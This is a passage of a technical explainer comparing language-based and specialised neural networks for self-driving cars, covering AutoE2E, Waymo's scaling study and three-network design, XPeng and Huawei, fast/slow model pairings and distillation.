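Other developers think a language model is the wrong place to start. Lou Tiancheng, co-founder and chief technology officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, writes in an essay for the business site KrASIA that "language describes the world, while driving enters it." He argues that a system can sound coherent and still misjudge distance, momentum or another driver's intent. Lou would use language models to search recorded driving, generate tests, explain decisions and perhaps do some of the planning. But he thinks the hardest part of driving is negotiating with people who are themselves guessing what the car will do, and he doesn't expect fluency to help much with that.

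### Space, time and words

To pass a cyclist safely, a driver has to judge a gap of about a metre while both are moving. People do this without putting it into words, and advocates of specialised models see no reason for a network to use words either. Recorded driving shows how cyclists move when a car approaches from behind, whereas the web mostly contains descriptions of this.

These advocates also argue that describing a scene in words loses information. For example, "Cyclist ahead, likely to move out" omits the angle of the cyclist's front wheel and the exact width of the gap. Writing also takes time, because each token needs another pass through the network. A car travelling at 12 metres a second covers six metres if the model writes for half a second.

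The objection that words lose information applies only if the planner receives nothing else. In Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's VLA, the action head can also use what the model computed from the images, and NVIDIA's models planned better with written explanations than without them. Slowness is the more serious problem. Developers can leave out the written explanations, as NoRD's developers did, but a network with billions of parameters still takes longer to run than one with millions on the same chip.

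### AutoE2E, a small model without language

In November 2026, the Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, released a model that shows how little a specialised network needs. *AutoE2E* (2026) has 79.9 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Qwen-Drive-1.0. It always takes the same inputs: images from six cameras, a detailed map, the chosen route, and the car's own motion over the past 6.4 seconds.

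The model first converts the camera images into a view from above, a grid of 300 by 200 cells, each 60 centimetres square. The grid reaches 120 metres ahead of the car, 60 metres behind it and 60 metres to either side. For each cell, the model calculates where points at four heights above that patch of road would appear in each image, and collects visual features from around those places. The cell that contains the cyclist gets features from the pixels that show her. Each cell ends up holding 256 numbers. The model builds a grid for the present moment and for seven earlier ones, half a second apart, then merges all eight so that the result can reflect how she has been moving.

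Next comes the navigation data. The map arrives as 14 layers drawn on a similar grid, including lane boundaries, crosswalks and stop lines. The route has two layers, a corridor 3.5 metres wide and a marker at the destination. With *M* for the map, *R* for the route and *B* for a grid of features, the model combines them as

$$B_{\text{nav}} = E_{\text{map}}(M) + \sigma(g) \odot E_{\text{route}}(R), \qquad B_{\text{fused}} = B_{\text{img}} + F(B_{\text{img}}, B_{\text{nav}})$$

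The two *E* terms are small networks that turn the drawings into features. The learned numbers *g*, which σ maps to between 0 and 1, control how much weight the route gets. *F* lets each cell of the camera grid take information from eight points in the navigation grid. *F* outputs zero at the start of training, so attaching the map can't disrupt what the camera network already does.

A recurrent planner then works through the next 6.4 seconds in 64 steps. It is a small network with a memory that it updates at every step. Each time, it looks up 16 points on the fused grid, revises the memory, and outputs an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*. Alpamayo-R1 outputs the same 64 pairs of numbers, so the two designs differ in how they reach a plan rather than in the form it takes. Equations much like Alpamayo-R1's turn AutoE2E's pairs into a speed *v* and a heading *θ* at each step, and these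 give the position:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + v_t\cos\theta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t$$

For example, a car travelling at 12 metres a second around a bend with a radius of 100 metres changes heading by about 0.7 degrees at each step. The planner uses no random noise, so the same inputs always give the same path.

The Autoware group reused the camera network from BEVFormer v2, a published perception model, without changing it. This network holds about 98 per cent of the parameters. The group trained only 1.45 million parameters, first on nuPlan, a planning dataset recorded in several cities, and then on 38,847 moments from KITScenes, a dataset from German cities.

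On 11,035 other moments from KITScenes, the average displacement error was 0.745 metres over three seconds and the final error was 2.02 metres. Over five seconds, the errors grew to 1.94 and 5.56 metres. On a smaller set of 202 moments, a car that held its velocity would have had an average error of 1.16 metres over three seconds. AutoE2E's average error was 0.74 metres, and Qwen-Drive-1.0's was 0.76 metres.

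These results make AutoE2E look better than it is, because the developers reconstructed each route from the lanes that the human driver went on to use. This gave the model a good hint about the path it was supposed to predict. The Autoware group acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the map or route improved accuracy. By a strict measure, the planned path kept a two-metre-wide car inside the route corridor at only about 40 per cent of steps.

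The developers also say that they have no validated closed-loop result and that neither released version passed the project's own automated quality check. They tested the version trained only on nuPlan in five scenes, using NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. It hit nothing, but in four scenes it left the road within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking control.

The group traced this to the record of the car's own turning. In human driving, how a car is turning now strongly predicts how it will turn a moment later, so the network had learned to continue the turn. In closed loop, its own small steering errors entered that record, and it continued those too. When the developers replayed the drives with the turning record set to zero, the plans stayed within about two degrees of straight, even when the simulated car had already drifted five to ten degrees off its lane.

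This diagnosis is a fair example of what advocates mean by a model that is easy to inspect. The developers changed one input, held the rest constant and compared the results, with no randomness affecting them. VLA developers could run the same experiment on a larger model, but it would cost more. The Autoware group complains that VLA researchers mostly assume that a reasoning trace matches what the car did, without checking.

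But a small network isn't necessarily easy to interpret. AutoE2E's grid consists of learned numbers, and the developers switched off the part that would have translated it into a picture of the road. They could reconstruct the route almost perfectly from the network's internal features, yet the planned paths often strayed from the corridor. The route information was present in the network but didn't reliably determine the planned path, which is very similar to the problem with reasoning traces.

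Lou goes further and wants engineers to be able to tell, after a failure, whether the system misperceived the scene, formed the wrong intention, carried out a good intention badly, or wrongly predicted how other traffic would respond. These errors are hard to separate in a single end-to-end network, whatever its size.

### How far driving data can take a model

AutoE2E's developers trained their planner on a modest amount of driving data. Waymo has far more. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of recordings from human drivers in Waymo's cars to measure how a specialised model improves as it grows.

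Their models work inside a modular system. They take in road lines, traffic-light states, and the positions, speeds and sizes of other road users over the past five seconds, but no camera images. Each model predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, which can include Waymo's own car. It generates their movements as motion tokens, much as a language model generates words. The lower the probability the model gave to what people then did, the higher the training loss.

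Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of computing effort. For each level they found the best balance between the size of the model and the number of training examples. With *C* for the amount of computation used in training, the best achievable loss followed

$$L(C) = a\,C^{\,b} + L_\infty$$

where *a*, *b* and *L*<sub>∞</sub> are constants fitted to the results, and *b* is negative. If *b* were −0.1 (an invented value), each tenfold increase in computation would remove about a fifth of the remaining distance between the loss and *L*<sub>∞</sub>. The best model size *N* and number of examples *D* grew as

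$$N \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}$$

so a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

This is the best evidence that models trained only to drive improve predictably. A company can estimate how much a larger training run will improve a model before paying for it, as language-model developers do. For a given amount of computing, the best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it much easier to run in a car. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this may be because driving needs less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does, which would fit Lou's view. Another possible explanation they give is that the recordings are mostly of uneventful driving in a straight line. The models' task was also easier than a camera-based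 network's, because other software had already detected the road users.

The constant *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a lower limit that the loss approaches but doesn't cross, and the fit was much worse without it. Some of it may reflect unpredictability in traffic, because nobody can know whether a cyclist will pull out. But Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited inputs also contribute, along with the size of the dataset and overlap between examples. More hours of driving can't supply information that the inputs leave out, such as the cyclist's glance over her shoulder.

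Lower loss is of little use unless the cars drive better, so Waymo also tested the models in closed loop. After brief extra training to follow a route, each model drove 30-second scenarios among both replayed and responsive road users. A scenario counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell as training computation rose. Two of the three conditions measure resemblance to a human rather than safety, and Baniodeh and colleagues warn that they tested too narrow a range of computing budgets to establish a law for closed-loop failures. Still, better simulated driving is more persuasive than lower loss alone.

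Another experiment gives some evidence against the claim that no company can record enough driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on the movements of everyone except the Waymo car, then tested how well the models predicted the Waymo car's own movements. Ten miles of observing others was as useful as two to three miles of Waymo's own driving. A car on a busy street observes many other vehicles at once, so a model can learn more from its recordings than its mileage suggests, although all of these observations were made around Waymo cars.

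None of these experiments included a model with language pretraining, so they don't show whether one would have reached a lower loss floor. The loss is also an average over mostly ordinary traffic, so it could fall steadily while the model remained poor at handling events that are rare in the data.

### Learning by predicting the scene

A network trained by imitation gets only a short path to copy at each recorded moment. Supporters of world-action models want to use the rest of the recording too, by training the network to predict what the whole scene will look like next. To predict that a cyclist will move out around a van, the network has to represent the van, the gap and her speed. It can learn this from video without object labels or written explanations.

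LAW, one of the systems covered by the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), shows the basic method. Let *z*ₜ be the network's features for the scene at time *t*, and *τ*ₜ the trajectory it plans to follow. Training looks for a function *f* such that

$$f(z_t, \tau_t) \approx z_{t+1}$$

and penalises the difference between the predicted features and those that the network computes once the next images arrive. Because the prediction depends on the trajectory, a network of this kind can in principle compare one plan with another. A language model can state that cyclists swing out to pass parked vans, but that sentence doesn't give her position 1.5 seconds from now.

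Prediction also takes time, so leaving out language doesn't make a system fast if developers replace it with an equally long calculation. The Chinese carmaker XPeng warns in *X-Mind* (2026) that running a separate world model before the driving model makes the car too slow to respond. XPeng's model instead predicts a rough sketch of the future, not full images, and then chooses its action. The sketch compresses 12 future frames into 96 tokens, about as many as in a short paragraph of text.

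A deeper difficulty with learning consequences from recordings is that each one shows only what happened after the action the driver took. If drivers nearly always gave cyclists room, the network has little evidence of what happens when a car doesn't. Lou makes the related point that recordings of human driving teach a model how people respond to human drivers, so once a car starts to behave differently, developers have to observe the new responses rather than assume them. He concludes that a world model needs continual correction from real driving, and that realistic-looking video doesn't guarantee that the model is useful.

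### What Tesla and Wayve argue

In public, Tesla and Wayve mostly argue for a single network over separate modules, although people often cite them as the leading supporters of training a network purely to drive. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said in 2025 that the company used to prefer separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult." Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, contrasts his company's single large network with the older practice of splitting driving into components and building them largely by hand. Wayve says its network adapts more easily to new cities.

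According to Understanding AI, both companies also appeal to the Bitter Lesson, the observation that simple designs with more data and computation often beat elaborate ones. This is a good argument against hand-written rules, but it gives no particular reason to avoid language pretraining and could equally support a general model trained on everything. In Understanding AI's view, Waymo's system without its fast sensor network would closely resemble Tesla's and Wayve's.

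Wayve is an unusual advocate of driving without language because it has also developed models that use language. In 2023 it presented LINGO-1, a model that commented on driving. LINGO-2, presented in 2024, produced both a driving path and a commentary, and Wayve tested it on public roads. The company's main argument is still for large-scale learning from driving.

### Huawei and the Chinese dispute over VLA

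Chinese companies have argued about language more directly. In August 2025 Richard Jin (Jin Yuzhi), who runs Huawei's car-technology business, rejected vision-language-action models (VLAs) outright. He said in KrASIA's *Nothing is free* that their developers were relying on what language models had learned from the internet, an approach that looked clever but wouldn't lead to full autonomy. He said Huawei's alternative, "world action" (WA), "removes the language layer and directly turns perception into control."

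Gasgoo's *Who Is Paving the Way for L3 Scaling?* reports that Huawei's position hadn't changed by the spring of 2026, when it launched the second version of the design. This version has a "world engine" in the cloud and a "world action model" in the vehicle. The engine trains the driving model by reinforcement learning among simulated road users who respond to one another. The vehicle's model is a mixture of experts, a network that activates only the parts suited to the scene. According to Gasgoo's *Huawei Qiankun Intelligent Driving*, this design halves the delay between sensing and acting and reduces hard braking by 30 per cent.

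Those figures don't come from a comparison with a VLA, so they can't show that removing language was responsible. Huawei's system had covered 7.28 billion kilometres by January 2026, which shows that the company can deploy it widely. But Huawei still describes it as assisted driving that requires an attentive human driver, so the distance is not evidence for Jin's claim about full autonomy.

Like Huawei, the carmaker NIO and the software supplier Momenta put a world model at the centre of their systems, according to *车模型世界和传统自动驾驶模型有什么区别？* (光电寻常栈, 2026), a self-published column. It reports that NIO's model directly outputs steering and pedal signals and has reached more than 460,000 cars. The column places XPeng, Li Auto, Xiaomi and BYD in a different group, which combines world models with VLAs. Momenta's R7 model was in production cars by August 2026, according to DoNews' *物理AI重塑智驾* (2026).

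Supporters of VLAs have been just as confident. All About Industries reports that Zhou Guang, head of the start-up Yuanrong Qixing, believes a VLA at its worst now beats a conventional end-to-end system at its best. According to the same article, a senior engineer at the chip company Horizon Robotics considers all of these designs variations on end-to-end learning. XPeng's latest system gives that view considerable support.

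### XPeng's VLA without the translation step

In 2025 XPeng's founder, He Xiaopeng, said he knew of no other Chinese carmaker with a genuine VLA. By November his company was preparing a second-generation VLA without the language step that most people associate with the name. Yuan Tingting, a product director at XPeng, said the company had removed the "crutch of language" but insisted that the model was still a VLA (GMT8 Press, 2025).

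According to XPENG (2026), older systems translated what the cameras saw into language, reasoned about it, and then produced an action, while the new system goes from vision to action without the translation. In NYU's summary of a talk, *XPENG VLA2.0* (2025), Xianming Liu calls the design "Vision-Implicit Token-Action". The implicit tokens are internal codes that carry information between vision and action and don't have to correspond to words.

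XPeng's driving models still use language. Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* describes a single model that combines visual, linguistic and motion data. XPeng's research model in *X-Foresight* (2026) takes language instructions, camera images and the car's own state as input. At each step it predicts the car's action, an overhead map of the surroundings, and compressed tokens for what each camera will show next. A separate network can turn those tokens into realistic images and feed them back to the model as new observations, so it can keep driving in a simulated future.

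XPeng added this predictive model to its cars in an update announced in August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026), the system forecasts what nearby road users may do over the next six seconds and keeps a memory of the past 30 seconds. It generates several trajectories by flow matching, the method that Alpamayo-R1 uses, and reinforcement learning helps it choose among them. XPeng has permission to test robotaxis in Guangzhou with nobody in the driver's seat, but it described the customer version as a supervised system in its March announcement.

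XPeng's system now looks much like Huawei's world action system, as Huawei describes it. It goes from perception to action without generating text, and it predicts how the scene will develop. The two may still differ in where their networks' weights came from. *X-Mind* refers to the "deep backbone of large language models", which suggests that at least some of XPeng's models began as language models. In its March announcement, XPeng didn't say whether the production system began that way. If it did, the car would contain a language model that no longer generates text, and the system would still be a VLA in the sense of a driving model built on a vision-language model.

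XPeng has also criticised VLAs for opposite reasons. In March it complained that they pass through language on the way to an action, but in *X-Mind* it said that they mostly map perception directly to action and fail to predict. Each description fits some VLAs. The term "world model" is no more precise. At Baidu, it means a simulator that tests the driving system, and Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) quotes the company's Wang Liang calling it an "examiner". A buyer can't tell from either label how a car's network learned to drive or what it computes on the road.

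### Where the examples run out

Supporters of language models reply that a network trained only on driving records will be unreliable in situations those records rarely cover. AutoE2E's trips off the road are weak evidence for this, because they were caused by its tendency to copy its own recent turning. Alpamayo-R1, which has a language model, also sometimes left the road in the same simulator. Simulated driving, like the kind Huawei runs in the cloud, can train a network to recover from its mistakes without any language.

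A driving model can also perform much worse in unfamiliar surroundings. The Autoware group ran UniAD, an end-to-end model trained on nuScenes, on the German recordings without retraining it. After three seconds, its plans were on average ten metres from the human driver's position, whereas holding the car's velocity constant would have given an error of 3.2 metres. Both the cameras and the cities were different from those in nuScenes, so the result doesn't show that UniAD's design is bad. AutoE2E's nuPlan version hadn't trained on the German recordings either, and its error was only 2.3 metres.

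The argument for language is strongest when an event matters because of what it implies. The 光电寻常栈 column praises world models using the example of a ball that rolls into the road. A driver who sees only the ball should already slow down, because a child may be running after it. The column credits the model's grasp of physical laws, but no law of physics connects a ball to a child. A specialised network would have to learn the connection from recordings of children chasing balls, while web text mentions it often.

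Developers of specialised models can search for such recordings or simulate them. Baniodeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which Zheng and others assembled 30,000 hours of driving from 23 kinds of scenario and found significant gains when they increased the share of rare scenarios. This works for the kinds of event that somebody has thought to collect. The Autoware group evidently doesn't expect its small model, AutoE2E, to handle everything else, since the group plans to connect it to a reasoning model. AutoE2E would run ten times a second and the reasoning model once a second.

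## The case for combining a fast driving network with a slower language model

The Autoware group hopes to pair its small model with a reasoning model, and Waymo already uses a similar pairing in its robotaxis. The argument for combining the two kinds of network is that they have different weaknesses. A specialised network can measure the gap beside a cyclist quickly and precisely, but its training drives may include no burning cars. A language model can learn about burning cars from the many texts and pictures on the web, but it is slow and often misjudges distance.

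Developers can run the driving network and the language model together in the car. They can also keep the large model in a data centre and use it to train a small one, which then drives alone. Waymo uses both approaches.

### Waymo's three networks

The sensor fusion encoder in Waymo's system, the Waymo Foundation Model, takes in camera, lidar and radar readings over time. For the cyclist, lidar supplies the distance, and the software matches that measurement to the camera pixels that show her. The encoder produces a list of objects that engineers can read, along with embeddings, which are learned arrays of numbers. Understanding AI suspects that these resemble the embeddings in a method Waymo published in 2024, in which every object has its own array and training determines what the array holds. A pedestrian's array might record the position of her head and arms, so a cyclist's could include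 her glance over her shoulder.

The second part, the driving VLM, works from camera images. It was trained using Gemini and then fine-tuned on Waymo's own driving data. The third part, the world decoder, uses the outputs of the other two to predict what other road users will do, draw a detailed map, and generate the car's trajectory. It also produces signals that help the separate validation layer check that trajectory. A slide by Tsui labels the link from the VLM to the decoder "VLM embeddings", so the VLM doesn't have to convert its output into text.

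Waymo illustrates the division of work with a vehicle on fire. Suppose the vehicle is at the side of the road and the lane next to it is clear. The sensor fusion encoder can detect the stationary vehicle, locate its edges, and measure enough free space to get by. With only this information, the decoder could reasonably plan to drive past. The VLM adds a signal that the vehicle is on fire, which, according to Waymo, can prompt the car to take another route or turn around. The decoder still needs the encoder's measurements to find room for the turn, and if a cyclist appears during the turn, the encoder has to detect her in time.

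This example is an illustration, and Waymo reports no test of it. As with the traffic officer's gesture, a specialised network could learn the right response from enough examples, but Gemini's training already included fires.

In August 2026, after more than 200 million autonomous miles, Waymo said that VLMs reason well about scenes such as a police officer giving hand signals at a collision, but respond too slowly to control the car and don't have a good enough sense of space by themselves. Its cars therefore use the VLM for "hints" and rely on the faster network for immediate control.

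Dolgov told Understanding AI that using one network for everything, as EMMA does, is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". He gave the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, when milliseconds matter. Separate parts also make testing easier. If engineers know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the encoder found them all, without having to work out why the car moved as it did.

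Waymo's opinion deserves some weight because the company built EMMA and then chose a different design for its cars. But that opinion applies to the models Waymo has tried, on computers that fit in its vehicles. Waymo's descriptions of the system include no results with the VLM removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the VLM contributes to the company's safety record.

### What the slow network passes on

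Other companies give the language model a narrower role. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a slow vision-language model that supplies "structured semantic guidance" to the planner. The model never outputs a trajectory, and Mobileye keeps it out of safety-critical control. General Motors is developing a "Dual Frequency VLA". According to Snyder's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (2026), a large model would determine, for example, whether an object in the road is a branch or a cinder block, and a small one would steer and brake.

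Engineers can easily check a short message from the language model, such as "cinder block", but the message may leave out something the fast network needs, such as which way the block is rolling. This is the usual objection to joining two networks, and Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise it in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* against DriveVLM's two-part version, in which the networks exchange only trajectories. Their design lets the fast network read the slow one's internal features.

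The slow network is LMDrive, an existing driving model with a seven-billion-parameter language model inside it. As each of its layers processes a token, it stores two arrays: a key, which helps later calculations judge whether the token is relevant, and a value, which holds the token's content. Li and colleagues added a fast network of 337 million parameters with the same number of layers. Each fast layer takes in the current camera image, forms queries *Q*, and compares them with both sets of keys:

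$$\mathrm{Attn}\left(Q_{\text{fast}},\; [K_{\text{slow}};\, K_{\text{fast}}],\; [V_{\text{slow}};\, V_{\text{fast}}]\right)$$

The better a key matches a query, the more of its value the layer takes in. Information flows only from the slow network to the fast one, so the fast network can reuse the stored arrays many times before the slow one updates them. The fast network runs at every simulation step, or every 50 milliseconds, and the slow one adds a new image every fourth step.

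The slow network's information can be 0.15 seconds out of date, and in that time a car going 12 metres a second travels 1.8 metres. During training, Li and colleagues left a random number of the latest images out of the slow network's stored features, so the fast network had to learn to correct old information with the new image. This reduced its error on recorded driving from 0.037 to 0.031 metres.

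The driving results are mixed. On 32 short routes in the CARLA simulator, LMDrive by itself repeated its previous command at every other step because it couldn't compute a new one in time. It completed 37 per cent of the average route, compared with 94 per cent with the fast network attached. However, collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre, so the overall driving score, which takes collisions into account, rose only from 28.8 to 32.9. Li and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to the car now getting through traffic that it hasn't learned to handle safely.

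Li and colleagues also ran the fast network at half the rate. It completed 82 per cent of the average route and had an overall score of 34.0, slightly better than at full rate. Quicker control evidently got the car further without improving its overall driving. The experiment also doesn't show that the language model helped, because they compared the pair with the slow network alone but not with a fast network alone.

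The slow network can be any network that takes too long to run at every step. In *SWIFT* (2026) it is a world model, which stores predicted features covering the time until its next update plus the delay in computing that update. The fast network can then use a forecast of the present as well as a record of the past. The case for using a language model as the slow network still depends on the knowledge it contains.

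### When the two disagree

Near the burning vehicle, the encoder's output indicates a clear lane while the VLM's signal favours turning back. In Waymo's design, the decoder resolves this conflict using weights learned in training. That should work well for conflicts that are common in the training data. Fires are rare in recorded driving, though, so the decoder may have had few examples from which to learn when the VLM's signal should outweigh a clear lane. Waymo can add simulated examples, but it hasn't published how well the decoder handles such conflicts.

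Mobileye gives the fast system all safety-critical control, so the language model can't cause an emergency stop if it hallucinates an obstacle. But the language model presumably also can't cause one when it alone has recognised a real danger.

In *ASSCG*, Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide when to use the slow language model. They started with AsyncDriver, in which a 13-billion-parameter language model guides a fast planner at every frame of a simulated drive. AsyncDriver scored 65.00 on a set of difficult scenarios, while GameFormer, the type of fast planner it is based on, scored 62.05. The language model's guidance therefore seems to help on average.

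But in some stretches the language model made the driving worse. Ang and colleagues list misjudged distances, imagined objects in hidden areas and misread local rules as typical causes. They tried consulting the model at various fixed intervals in 14 types of scenario. Consulting it at every frame worked best in some types, consulting it at only one frame in 50 worked best in others, and never consulting it worked best in one.

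Ang and colleagues added a network, called a gate, that at each frame requests new guidance from the language model, reuses the last guidance, or ignores it. To train the gate, they drove each training scene with several fixed schedules and had the gate copy the best one. They then improved it using reinforcement learning with a small penalty for each request. They left the rest of AsyncDriver unchanged.

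| How the planner uses the language model | Score |
|---|---|
| At every frame | 65.00 |
| At every fifth frame | 64.27 |
| When the gate chooses, without the option to ignore guidance | 66.71 |
| When the gate chooses, with that option | 67.28 |

The full gate queried the language model in about a fifth of frames, almost the same rate as the fixed five-frame schedule, but scored three points higher. The timing of the queries mattered more than their number, and some of the gain came from rejecting bad guidance. All the differences are fairly small. PDM-Closed, a planner with no language model, scored 64.18 on the same scenarios. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't prove that language-model reasoning is necessary.

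### Will one network win in the end?

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, began with two systems but has since argued for one. According to KrASIA, it used to consider a fast end-to-end network sufficient for about 95 per cent of everyday driving and left the other 5 per cent to a vision-language model. *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* (Gabriella, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the company announced a new design that integrates the two more closely.

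*MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later research model from Li Auto and two universities, goes further by passing image, text and trajectory tokens through the same weights. Huang, Zhu and colleagues argue that when a separate network plans the path, the VLM forms its features without any information about the action, and most of its potential is wasted. In their model, errors in the text or the trajectory adjust every layer during training. To save time, the model can skip the text and produce only a trajectory, so it has a fast and a slow mode without a second network. It scored slightly above the human drivers on Waymo's collection of rare situations, which shows that a single network can plan well, at least in an open-loop test.

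Huang, Zhang and colleagues make similar complaints in *AutoMoT*, which credits two-network designs with speed but calls them "burdensome". Their own single model nevertheless runs its reasoning and planning at different rates. The two camps disagree less than it seems, since both now accept that writing an explanation before every steering adjustment takes too long.

Wayve and Tesla object more generally that scale favours simple designs, an argument known as the Bitter Lesson. Understanding AI quotes Anguelov as replying that Waymo is "on the practical side" and "will take the thing that works best." In his experience, a few large components are better than many small ones. Understanding AI adds that Waymo could remove the sensor fusion encoder if it stopped being useful.

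All three of Waymo's parts are learned, so they also improve with more data, and the usual warning against hand-written rules doesn't apply to them. But people chose the number of parts and the job of each, and a large enough network might find a better arrangement. A larger network is also slower, so unless car computers improve as fast as the models grow, larger models will worsen the slowness that is one of Waymo's two complaints about VLMs. Developers who want the benefits of a very large model may have to run it outside the car.

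### Training a small model with a large one

In distillation, a large model called the teacher supplies targets for a small one called the student. Suppose the teacher gives a 70 per cent probability to following the cyclist, 25 per cent to passing her with plenty of room, and 5 per cent to passing close (these numbers are invented). The recording shows only that the human driver followed her. The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities that a wide pass would have been reasonable and a close one wouldn't.

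With *p*<sub>T</sub>(*k*) and *p*<sub>S</sub>(*k*) for the probabilities that the teacher and student give to option *k*, a simple training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{drive}} + \alpha \sum_k p_T(k)\,\ln\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

The first term is the ordinary error against the recorded drive. The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and *α* sets its weight. If the student gives 50, 25 and 25 per cent to the three options, the sum is about 0.155. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Developers can also train the student to reproduce the teacher's internal features. *RT-VLA* (2026) traces that idea to earlier work which found that such features help to train compact models.

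A student that learns only from recorded human drives gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that practice by having the teacher respond to situations the student has got itself into. If the student writes out its plan, the teacher grades the student's text token by token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) uses this method as its main point of comparison.

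General Motors uses on-policy distillation with a teacher that doesn't use language. The teacher learns by trial and error in a simple simulator that has no realistic images and runs 50,000 times faster than real time. It then guides a student that receives realistic sensor data from the same simulated drive. Snyder says 30 minutes of this distillation can capture the equivalent of 12 hours of reinforcement learning.

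Waymo adapts its foundation model into three large teachers. One drives, one simulates traffic and one, the Critic, judges driving. Each is too big for routine use, so Waymo distils it into a smaller student. The driving student has the same structure as the large model, which suggests that the VLM in the car is a small copy of a larger one. Waymo says that distillation makes its students improve much faster with scale, but gives no figures. In Waymo's scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues found that bigger models drove better in simulation. This provides some indirect support, because a teacher too big for the car should then have something extra to teach its student.

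NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which takes video from up to seven cameras, with a two-billion-parameter action head. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends that developers use it as an offline teacher for models that will run in cars, and also to label recorded driving and evaluate smaller models. The licence allows companies to sell cars that use models distilled from it.

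It isn't clearly much better at driving than the model before it. On 1,434 difficult samples, the best of its six trajectories was on average 0.911 metres from the recorded one, compared with 0.916 for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. Its closed-loop score was 1.50 (±0.13) against 1.37 (±0.10), so the margins of error overlap. On NVIDIA's test of reasoning about driving, it scored 0.433, while GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 0.502.

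The model's main strength is connecting words to objects. When NVIDIA asked it to draw boxes around the road users it mentioned, their overlap with the correct boxes scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a general Qwen model of about the same size scored 0.17. This is useful in a labeller because a reviewer can check which cyclist an explanation refers to. NVIDIA says the model's explanations also agree with those of experts better than the Qwen model's do (0.652 against 0.450). But NVIDIA gives the same two figures for a question-answering test, so one of the pairs may be a copying error.

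### DiMA

*Distilling Multi-modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hegde, Yasarla and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail what a small planner can gain from a language model that is removed after training. Its method, DiMA, developed by researchers at Qualcomm and Johns Hopkins University, starts with a vision-based planner such as UniAD. The planner's scene encoder turns camera images into tokens representing the bird's-eye view, the car itself, other road users and the map, which the planner uses to choose a path. During training, a language model receives the same tokens, so training on its errors can also improve the encoder that stays in the car. A KL-divergence term in the training loss penalises differences between the planner and the language model.

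The planner first trains alone for 60 passes through the data, then for 30 more with the language model. In the second stage, the language model plans paths and answers questions about the scene. It also fills in hidden parts of the view from above, predicts what that view will look like up to three seconds later, and works out what changes when the developers add or remove a vehicle. If they add a vehicle on the left, for example, it has to adjust the path and explain that the self-driving car can no longer merge left. After training, the developers can remove the language model and run the planner alone.

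The supplement to *Distilling Multi-modal Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* compares the resulting planner with ordinary UniAD on nuScenes. None of the planners in the table received the car's own speed and past motion, the shortcut that makes many nuScenes scenes easy.

| nuScenes scenes | UniAD, error in metres | UniAD trained with DiMA, error in metres |
|---|---|---|
| All test scenes | 0.95 | 0.59 |
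| Difficult scenes, mostly turns | 1.16 | 0.92 |
| Overtaking | 1.45 | 0.86 |
| Resuming from a stop | 1.94 | 0.90 |
| Three-point turn, absent from training | 1.71 | 1.13 |

The errors are averages over one, two and three seconds ahead. The collision rate across all test scenes also fell, from 0.40 to 0.06 per cent. These are large gains for a planner that uses no language model on the road, though all the tests are open-loop.

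It is harder to say how much of the gain came from language. Hegde and colleagues repeated the training with a smaller planner, VAD-Tiny, and varied the exercises. Its error on the difficult scenes was 1.37 metres without DiMA. Training with the language model and only the hidden-view exercise reduced the error to 1.22 metres. Using only the prediction exercise reduced it to 1.16, only the vehicle-editing exercise to 1.09, and all three together to 0.97. Filling in a view and predicting the next one don't need words, and a world model could do both. Some of the language model's training questions also came from Llama 3, a much larger model that had been given the correct positions and movements of nearby road users, and ordinary UniAD never had that material.

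*WPT* (2025), which uses a world model as the teacher and no language model, supports the suspicion that much of the benefit comes from having any good teacher. The small student model had an average error of 0.88 metres and a collision rate of 1.06 per cent when trained alone. Learning from the teacher reduced these to 0.66 metres and 0.24 per cent. The student still crashed about twice as often as the teacher, whose collision rate was 0.11 per cent.

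### Situations the training scenes leave out

The distillation loss measures agreement only in the scenes that developers use for training. If none of them contains a fire, the student gets no training on how the teacher would respond to one. The student may still respond correctly, because it has learned something similar from avoiding other hazards. But it has far fewer parameters than the teacher, and training uses them for whatever reduces the loss in the training scenes.

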